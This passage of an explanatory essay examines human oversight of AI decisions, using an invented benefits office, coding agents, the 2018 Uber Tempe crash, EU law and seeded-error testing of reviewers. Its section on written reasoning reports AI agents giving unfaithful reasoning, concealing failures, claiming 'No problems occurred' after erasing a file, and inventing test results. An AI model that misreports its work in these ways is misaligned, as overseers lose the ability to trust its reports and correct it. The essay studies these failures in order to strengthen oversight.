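The theory also fits the apartment experiments. Knowing that a model adds $350,000 for each bathroom does not tell anyone what an apartment is worth. By contrast, a reader can check the answer to a factual question in seconds when shown a passage from a trusted source that contains it.

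Yet some answers are much easier to verify than others. A highlighted route shows that a way out exists, but, as Fok and Weld note, a bad route doesn't show that there is no way out. The invented benefits office has a similar problem with refusals. If the model pays a claim because it found a tenancy agreement, the screen can show the agreement. If it refuses because it found none, there is nothing to show, and the reviewer has to search the file. The most useful display for a refusal is probably a list of the documents received, marked to show which ones the model could read.

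### The model's written reasoning

Many language models already write a chain of thought, an account in ordinary language of how they are working through a task. It looks like the missing explanation, and a review screen could display it. Whether it can stand in for an explanation depends partly on whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer.

Reviewers cannot assume that an agent's stated reasoning is faithful. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what had driven their actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. Unfaithful reasoning can be hard to recognise because it may be sensible. For example, the model in the invented office might refuse a claim because of the claimant's postcode but write three sensible sentences about income.

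An agent's account of events can be badly wrong. In one of the file-mishandling reports, an agent stated "No problems occurred" right after it had erased a file. In 68% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Zhong and colleagues collected only cases where something had gone wrong, so these figures don't show how often agents misreport in normal use. They do suggest that an agent's account is a poor guide when something has gone wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs it to be accurate.

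Even a faithful account of an agent's reasoning would not show the reviewer all of an action's effects or everything the agent missed. An agent that has not read a build script can't explain what the script will do, and a model can't list evidence it never opened. An agent may also state its intent accurately and then act differently. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, but the agents Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their plans.

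Written reasoning can still be useful if it points to things the reviewer can check. Fok and Weld consider its faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning largely irrelevant for that purpose. A reviewer can check "The March payslip shows net pay of £1,240" in a few seconds, and should do so even if the payslip played no part in the model's decision. "The claimant's circumstances do not suggest hardship" gives the reviewer nothing to check. Two of the five successful entries in Fok and Weld's table used written arguments in an interactive form, so being able to question a model may help. Long prose is less promising, since only 2% of people who answered logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiments said they had used the written explanations to validate the AI's answers.

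Faithfulness does matter when the office needs to know what caused the model's answer, for example to find out whether the model discriminates. The reviewer cannot determine that by reading the model's explanation. A technician could rerun the claim with a different postcode and see whether the answer changes, which would be better evidence than anything the model writes about itself.

### Deciding what the screen must show

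In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests and then design a better interface. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer where the AI seemed likely to award points unjustly. They also wanted to know more about how the AI made decisions.

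The experiments are a reason to be careful with that last request, because an account of the decision process may satisfy reviewers without helping them find errors. Information about where the system tends to fail seems more useful, since reviewers then know where to look. It is safer to design the screen around the errors it should help people catch.

1. Collect real examples of wrong decisions from complaints, appeals and audits. Include some from a random sample, because errors that nobody complained about may be of a different kind.
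2. Give each case, with the whole file, to someone who knows the work but not the error. Note which item gave the error away and how long it took to find.
3. Put that item on the screen next to the part of the decision it can confirm or contradict.
4. Show what approval will change in the world, and mark anything that nobody can reverse.
5. List what the system received but did not use, and where it searched if it claims to have found nothing.
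6. Put everything else behind a click. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this for a model's internals, since the people who saw the most detail in their first two experiments did worst.

For the invented office and a coding agent, the result might look like this.

| Error to catch | What the screen shows | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| The model read gross pay as net pay | The model's income figure beside an image of the payslip | Compares two numbers |
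| A refusal also stops the housing payment | Every payment that will change, with amounts and dates | Looks for a payment that should continue |
| The model never read the second payslip | All documents received, with unread ones at the top | Opens the unread payslip |
| A script deletes files outside the project | Files added, changed and deleted in a trial run | Looks for files that have nothing to do with the task |

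A better screen also lets the office review more claims. If the new layout cut the average review from five minutes to three, reviewers could get through 166 claims in the time that 100 take now. No layout can do the same for claims that need judgement, such as those about missed deadlines. For a sample of these, the screen could hide the model's answer until the reviewer has entered their own.

### Testing the screen

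The office can quickly test whether the screen shows an action's effects by asking reviewers, before they approve it, what approval will do. It then runs the action on a test copy of its records and compares the result with their answers. If a reviewer says "the claim is refused" and the test run also stops the rent, the screen has failed, however carefully the reviewer read it. To test whether reviewers can spot omissions, the office can take claims where a document changes the right answer, withhold that document from the model, and see whether reviewers notice that the model never received it.

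The office can test whether the new screen improves decisions by randomly assigning reviewers to the old screen or the new one and showing both groups the same claims. The set needs correct decisions as well as wrong ones, because a layout that made reviewers suspicious of everything would also stop more errors. The office should also record the time per claim, because reviewers may not keep up a slow check on a busy day.

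Reviewers' accuracy has to be measured, because they may prefer a screen that doesn't improve it. On logic questions in a study by Bansal and colleagues, 63% of people who saw one kind of expert-written explanation found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

If the screen includes explanations, some should be deliberately wrong, to test whether reviewers use them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the explanations for ten cases without telling the clinicians, so that each patient feature appeared with the wrong contribution to the recommended dose. The benefits office could do the same with old claims, so that no claimant is affected. If reviewers make the same decisions with shuffled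 explanations as with real ones, the office can take the explanations off the screen.

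## Giving the reviewer a working override

A reviewer who spots a wrong decision must also be able to change what happens next. Suppose a reviewer in the invented benefits office overturns a refusal and enters "pay", but an overnight job then copies the model's original answers into the payment system. The claimant gets nothing, although the reviewer's screen shows a successful override. Liu and Xu (2025) rule out this design in *Human-controllable AI*. They argue that a doctor who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to change it, and that the changed result must take effect.

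### Four ways to override a decision

A person can reject an action before it starts, stop it midway, take over the task, or reverse the result afterwards.

A reviewer can reject an action only if the system has an approval gate, and the rejected case then needs a next step. If the office's software lets a reviewer reject a refusal but not enter a payment, the claim goes back into a queue and the claimant still has no money. The designer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers, because a rent payment due on Friday can't wait all weekend the way a coding agent's request to delete a folder can.

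Stopping an action requires a safe state to stop in. If the office halts a payment run after 400 of 1,000 payments, it needs to know which 400 went out, or it may pay some people twice when it restarts. A car travelling at 45 mph cannot simply switch off. The stop also has to reach everything the system has set in motion, because stopping a coding agent does not necessarily stop a script that it launched a minute earlier. (Whether a learning system could come to resist interruption is a separate problem, which researchers study as safe interruptibility and the off-switch game.)

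Taking over demands the most from the person. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, where a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. A benefits reviewer can detect a wrong refusal by comparing two income figures. To take over, she has to know the status of every open claim and be able to decide each one herself. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 20 minutes, 1,000 claims take 333 hours, or a day's work for about 44 people. If an office kept only three reviewers when it introduced the model, they can't take over its work, even though they can switch it off.

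Reversing a decision requires a record of how things stood before, a way to undo each effect, and someone who finds the mistake in time. The office can pay arrears to a wrongly refused claimant, but it can't undo an eviction. The claimant is often the one who finds the mistake, so reversal mostly helps people who know they can appeal. Reversal can also do harm, for example if the office demands back £600 that a claimant has already spent on food.

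### How much time an override needs

An override prevents harm only if the person completes it in time:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Both sides run from the moment when the first sign of trouble becomes visible. A better stop button shortens only the time to act.

Suppose the invented office lets decisions go out without approval while a supervisor watches. The model finishes at 4 p.m. and the bank sends the money at 6 p.m., which leaves 120 minutes to stop the payments. The supervisor takes 60 minutes to notice that many payments look too high, 45 to trace this to misread payslips, and 30 to find someone in the IT department who can halt the run. This takes 135 minutes in total, so the money has already gone. If she could halt the run herself, she would need only about 105 minutes and could stop the payments in time. Moving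 the payments to the next morning would also give her enough time.

An approval gate makes the condition much easier to meet, because nothing happens until the reviewer answers and the only harm from a slow answer is the delay. When a person is on the loop, the system keeps acting while that person thinks, which in a moving car can leave only a few seconds to decide.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

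On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

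| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle that is standing still | Still looking down |
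| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

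According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system would have disengaged immediately if the operator had braked, steered, accelerated or pushed down a red knob. These controls were adequate, so the outcome depended on whether she had time to use them.

At 44 mph, the car needed about 2.1 seconds of maximum braking to stop. It came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on the pedestrian was where an attentive driver would normally look. The NTSB calculated that, to stop in time, such a driver would have had 1.9 seconds to notice her, realise that she was crossing and fully apply the brake. A driver who saw her as early as the sensors did would have had 3.5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The timing condition therefore held, narrowly, for someone watching the road.

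An operator relying on the car's alert could not have stopped in time, because the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. Even an alert at 1.2 seconds, when the system detected the emergency, would have been too late, though earlier braking could have made the impact less severe. The override could have stopped the car in time only if the operator had recognised the danger before the system did.

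The operator was not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although company policy banned phone use. She looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes or so. On her previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

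The design made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency and gave her very little help. The system did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded the pedestrian's movement history whenever it reclassified her, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was also supposed to give the operator time to take control, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

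Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, its automatic braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but in a track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom, a standard car of the same model also either avoided the test dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

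About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, who had to record unusual events as well as watch the road. Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely reviewed it. They knew phone use was a problem, because between April 2017 and February 2018 they had identified 18 operators who broke the rule against it.

The operator could probably have prevented this death by doing her job, which was to watch for rare failures. But Uber's fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times herself with the system driving. The NTSB says people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and cites research showing that they are worse at detecting failures when these are rare. A design that depends on constant attention will sometimes fail even if every operator means to follow the rules.

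### Losing the practice needed to take over

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* identifies a problem that develops more slowly. A designer automates whatever the technology allows and leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and the automation now does the work that provided that practice. A once-expert operator may therefore be out of practice when the system fails. Failures are also likely to occur in unusual situations, which call for more skill than routine work does.

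Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge described process operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, which later generations will not have. Her remedies included regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators. She thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely intervene.

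This also applies to people who only approve or reject decisions. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of "out-of-the-loop" work, because the person no longer controls the process directly. The reviewer in the invented benefits office is in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, since the office issues no decision without her, but she is out of the loop in Kaber and Endsley's older sense.

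Endsley and Kiris tested the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules. Some made every decision themselves, some left everything to the system, and others shared control with it. The system then failed, and they had to continue without it. People had less situation awareness under automation, that is, less grasp of what was happening and what was likely to happen next, and this was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They still perceived the basic facts but understood them less well. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working things out to passively receiving the system's answers.

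Kaber and Endsley looked for a better way to divide work between people and computers. Thirty students cleared coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, at ten levels of automation. In some trials, the computer handed over full manual control three times, for a minute each. During normal operation, students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. But Endsley and Kaber's fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also reports that people recovered less well from failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. The arrangement that works best in normal operation may therefore prepare people poorly for taking over.

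These experiments were short and measured lost awareness more than lost skill. The best-known recent evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations each.

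The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may still have had the skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to the AI's prompts. Either way, the result would be the same for a patient examined without AI.

Bainbridge's warning about later generations also has some experimental support. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before, and randomly assigned half of them to work with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill developers need to supervise a coding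 agent. However, the test came straight after a single session, and some people who used the assistant to ask for explanations did well.

Practice takes time away from review. If each reviewer in the invented office decided five claims a day from scratch, this would take 100 minutes, more than a fifth of a 7.5-hour day. That time is easier to justify if the office also uses those decisions as an independent check on the model.

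### Who can afford to disagree

A reviewer may have the time and skill to override a decision and still have good reasons not to. A reviewer in the invented office spends five minutes on each claim and gets through 90 a day. Suppose each override takes another 15 minutes, because she has to recalculate the award and write to the claimant. If she overturns ten decisions in a day, she finishes 60 claims instead of 90. If the office has a daily target of 90, it penalises her for finding errors, even if no manager intends that.

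Poland had a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, and its explanations include lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. The low rate could also mean that the groupings were usually right, but staff who fear their supervisors would probably leave many of the wrong ones in place too.

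Managers sometimes explicitly pressure reviewers to follow an algorithm. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), Ross and Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary set a target for keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal. The company said the tool was only a guide and did not determine coverage. But 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so employees who followed the target had almost no room for their own judgement.

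A reviewer with little control over a system can still be blamed when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish drew on cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts focused more on the mistakes of the operators or pilots than on the system that had shaped those mistakes.

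The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. But the strongest form of Elish's idea concerns people who could not have prevented the failure, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator probably could have. It is fair to hold her responsible for watching television, but harder to defend criminally charging only her when the NTSB also found that Uber's safety culture had contributed to the crash.

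In an approval queue, the log can shift blame for the system's failures onto the reviewer. It shows that she approved a wrong refusal at 3.42 p.m. but not that she had three minutes for the file or that her screen hid the second payslip. The office should record both. It should also count the time spent on an override as completed work and stop managers from disciplining reviewers for how often they disagree with the model.

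### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits are high-risk, so the invented office's model would be high-risk in the EU. Article 14 sets out the requirements for human oversight.

1. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use.
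2. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers both the intended use and misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee.
3. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both.
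4. The system must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to (a) understand its capacities and limits and spot anomalies, (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, (c) interpret its output correctly, (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and (e) intervene or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.
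5. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Member states can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum if their law considers the rule disproportionate.

Point (d) covers rejecting and reversing, and point (e) covers stopping. No paragraph explicitly requires that anyone be able to take over the task, or to complete an override before the harm becomes irreversible. A regulator could derive both requirements from the word "effectively", since oversight is not effective if nobody can reach the stop button in time. Article 14 contains little about authority, but Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A target that penalises overrides would be hard to reconcile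 with that duty.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

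European data protection authorities' guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. They reject a perfunctory approval step, even though it can satisfy the wording of Article 22.

The EU Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been unable to get a loan because of her score asked SCHUFA for information about it. The company argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender might not be able to explain the score and the company that could explain it would fall outside the rule.

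The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle how Article 22 applies to a reviewer and a model in the same office, but it suggests that courts will look at how much influence the automated result has in practice. The approval rate alone would be poor evidence of this, because even a perfect reviewer in the invented office would approve 98% of the decisions. Stronger evidence would be that reviewers follow the model even when the file contradicts it.

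### Repairing the role or relying on it less

Green thinks rules of this kind can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require a person to keep discretion over the final decision, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three assume, without support from the evidence, that people can reliably oversee algorithms.

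His second objection is that the requirement legitimises flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it knows makes serious mistakes and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the vendor can say the tool was only advisory, and the agency can say an employee made the final decision. If nobody could rely on the reviewer as a safeguard, the agency would have to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all.

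Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval through a democratic process.

Others accept much of this evidence but want to improve the reviewer's role. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An organisation can fix problems with each of these. The Tempe operator had the power to change the outcome for most of the trip, but she was not paying attention and the car alerted her too late.

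Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that overseers, like other officials, may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies keep offices despite this risk, but limit their powers, make their holders give reasons and let others check their decisions. Laux would apply similar safeguards to people who oversee AI. Gaube and colleagues also want to repair the role, through layers of oversight. Citing Green, they concede that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, and they leave open what should happen then.

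Liu and Xu propose matching the level of human control to the risk. The system could act alone on routine tasks, a person would supervise tasks of moderate risk, and a human would make high-risk decisions with the system only providing support. This gives people the most authority where mistakes matter most, but it doesn't address Green's concern that a system which officially only supports a decision may in practice determine it, as the *SCHUFA* case illustrates.

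Uber's changes after the Tempe crash suggest what repair can achieve. The company put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Such an alert might have come too late during the final five-second glance, but the 26.5-second glance on the previous lap would have triggered an alert more than 20 minutes before the crash.

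Uber also changed the car by keeping Volvo's automatic braking on, removing the one-second suppression and teaching the system to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. If that is right, the pedestrian would have survived even if the operator had never looked up. Uber did need to supervise its operators better, but the changes to the car would probably have done more to prevent this death.

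For the invented benefits office, this supports Green's order of questions. Before hiring more reviewers to catch misread payslips, the office should find out whether it can fix the misreading or stop using the model for claims that depend on payslips. Reviewers can then handle the remaining errors, provided the office has evidence that they catch such errors.

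## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An organisation with an approval gate usually knows how often its reviewers approve, because the software logs every click. The approval rate does not show whether they catch errors. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and could be doing so carefully or inattentively. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reported 93%. The rate may have risen because the agent improved or because users stopped reading the prompts.

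### Two rates and a break-even point

An organisation needs two other numbers to judge its reviewers. The detection rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer stops. The false override rate is the share of the system's right decisions that the reviewer overturns. Both are necessary because a reviewer could get a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything, or avoid false overrides by approving everything.

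Suppose reviewers in the invented benefits office check all 1,000 claims, with a detection rate of 50% and a false override rate of 2%. They fix 10 of the model's 20 errors but create about 20 new ones by overturning 2% of its 980 correct decisions. Their approval rate is 97%, yet their review increases the number of wrong decisions the office sends out from 20 to about 30.

| Reviewer in the invented office | Detection rate | False override rate | Approval rate | Wrong decisions after review |
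|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 98% | 0 |
| Overturns 2% of claims at random | 2% | 2% | 98% | 39 |
| Catches half the errors, rarely overturns a right decision | 50% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 15 |
| Catches half the errors, overturns more right decisions | 50% | 2% | 97% | 30 |

The break-even point follows from the same arithmetic. Call the share of decisions that the system gets wrong *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false override rate *f*. Out of *N* decisions, review removes *d* × *p* × *N* errors and adds *f* × (1 − *p*) × *N*. It reduces the total only if

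*f* < *d* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

In the invented office, *p* is 2% and *d* is 50%, so the false override rate has to stay below 0.5 × 20/980, or about 1%. Even reviewers who caught every error would do net harm if they overturned more than about 2% of correct decisions.

The formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose instead that reviewers mostly fix wrong refusals and mostly create wrong payments, and that the office considers a wrong refusal five times as bad as a wrong payment. The limit then rises to about 5%. The formula also assumes that overriding a wrong decision makes it right. That is true when the only choices are "pay" and "refuse", but a reviewer who corrects an amount may enter another wrong amount.

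A better model leaves reviewers less room for mistakes. If the model made only 5 errors in 1,000 claims, reviewers who caught half of them would need a false override rate below 0.25% to fix more errors than they created. Sending reviewers only risky claims gives them more room. The riskiest 100 claims in the invented office contain 12 errors, so the limit there is 6.8%. Reviewers who still caught half the errors and wrongly overrode 2% of right decisions would fix 6 errors and create about 2, leaving about 16 wrong decisions at the end of the day. They would do more good by reading a tenth of the claims than by reading all of them, provided their false override rate stayed at 2%. It might rise, because right decisions probably look most doubtful on risky claims.

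### Agreeing too readily and disagreeing too readily

Automation bias, or trusting the machine over contrary evidence, lowers the detection rate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide its effects into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a benefits reviewer lets a wrong payment through because the screen showed no warning. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without considering the evidence against it, as when the reviewer confirms a refusal for high income although the payslip in the file shows a low one. The research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review links automation bias to task complexity, time pressure, experience and people's confidence in their own decisions.

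People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a tool after seeing it err, sometimes even when they know it is more accurate. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, raises the false override rate. Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a right answer exists and the person could in principle find it. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used forecasts, such as how well a student will do on a course. Even the best predictor is often wrong in these tasks, so people have many occasions to lose faith in it.

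Repetition causes a different problem, habituation, in which people scrutinise a prompt less as they see more of the same kind. A reviewer with automation bias may read the payslip and still accept the model's output, whereas a habituated reviewer no longer reads it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the psychological distinction between fast, automatic judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning. Routine decisions encourage the fast kind, and people do not easily switch to the slow kind in the middle of a task. A reviewer working through an approval queue has to make that switch about once in 50 claims.

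### Planting known errors

The invented office cannot calculate its detection rate from ordinary work because it doesn't know which 20 claims the model got wrong. It can instead put known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review stream to test whether the reviewer catches them.

1. Start from the real errors that the office collected to design its screen, and sort them by kind. Include omissions, such as an unread document, as well as wrong figures.
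2. Rebuild each one as a complete claim, using an old file with the personal details changed. The file has to contain the evidence that would let a careful reviewer catch the error, and a second caseworker should confirm the right answer.
3. Place the claims at random in the normal queue, at all hours of the shift. Nothing in their format or numbering should give them away.
4. Intercept the decision after the reviewer clicks, so that no payment or letter goes out.
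5. Record whether the reviewer stopped the error, how long the review took and how many claims came before it.
6. Tell the reviewer the result soon afterwards.

To measure the false override rate, experienced caseworkers decide the day's overridden claims again, mixed with some approved ones, without knowing what the model or the reviewer decided. Reviewers who approve 97% of 1,000 claims produce about 30 overrides, which take 10 hours to redo at 20 minutes each. If 20 of the 30 are mistakes, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. One day of this work could be enough to show that the reviewers' false override rate is above the 1% break-even point.

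Detection takes longer to measure because seeded errors have to stay rare. The table shows what the office would learn if it planted ten errors a day and reviewers caught half of them.

| Seeded errors | Working days | 95% confidence interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 5 | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 40 | 45% to 55% |

A hundred seeded errors is a reasonable target for a team. That is enough to distinguish reviewers who catch half the errors from reviewers who catch a quarter, but not 50% from 55%. The intervals are calculated as if every seeded error were independent, so they are somewhat too narrow if a few reviewers do much better than the rest. Measuring one person takes much longer. If eleven reviewers share ten seeded errors a day, each would need about five months to see a hundred.

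The office could speed this up by seeding more errors, but the test would then be less like reviewers' normal work. Ten seeded errors a day already raise the share of wrong decisions in the queue from 2% to 3%. If a reviewer who reads 90 claims a day got ten seeded errors herself, about 12% of her queue would be wrong, and she would probably check more carefully than usual.

### How airports do it

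Airport security has used seeded errors for years in a system called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer (the screener) notices. Many countries require this system. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports want to change screeners' behaviour as well as measure it. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, partly because they become less inclined to report anything. Fake threats make targets more common and give screeners regular feedback, which real bags almost never provide. At many European airports, a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

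At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. This probably overstates how many real threats they would catch. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 of the images and judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as placing a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

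The hit rate can still be useful for comparing people, because screeners who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. An office could likewise trust hit rates more for ranking its reviewers than for estimating the exact share of errors each one catches.

The office's planted errors would have giveaways too, like the floating gun. If someone changes the income on a refusal letter but not the total at the bottom, reviewers may catch the mismatch without ever opening the payslip. Screeners in a small preliminary study by Riz à Porta and colleagues could describe several such giveaways. The office should therefore ask reviewers from time to time which claims looked planted, and stop using those claims.

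Reviewers who know about the test may also start to overturn anything odd, since missing a seeded error has a consequence and a false override may not. Their detection rate would rise, but the office could end up with more wrong decisions, so it should keep measuring false overrides during the test. If seeded errors help keep reviewers alert, the detection rate measured in a two-week trial may fall after the trial ends.

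### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic published the largest recent test of this kind in August 2026, when it made an automated check the default in its coding agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

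Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

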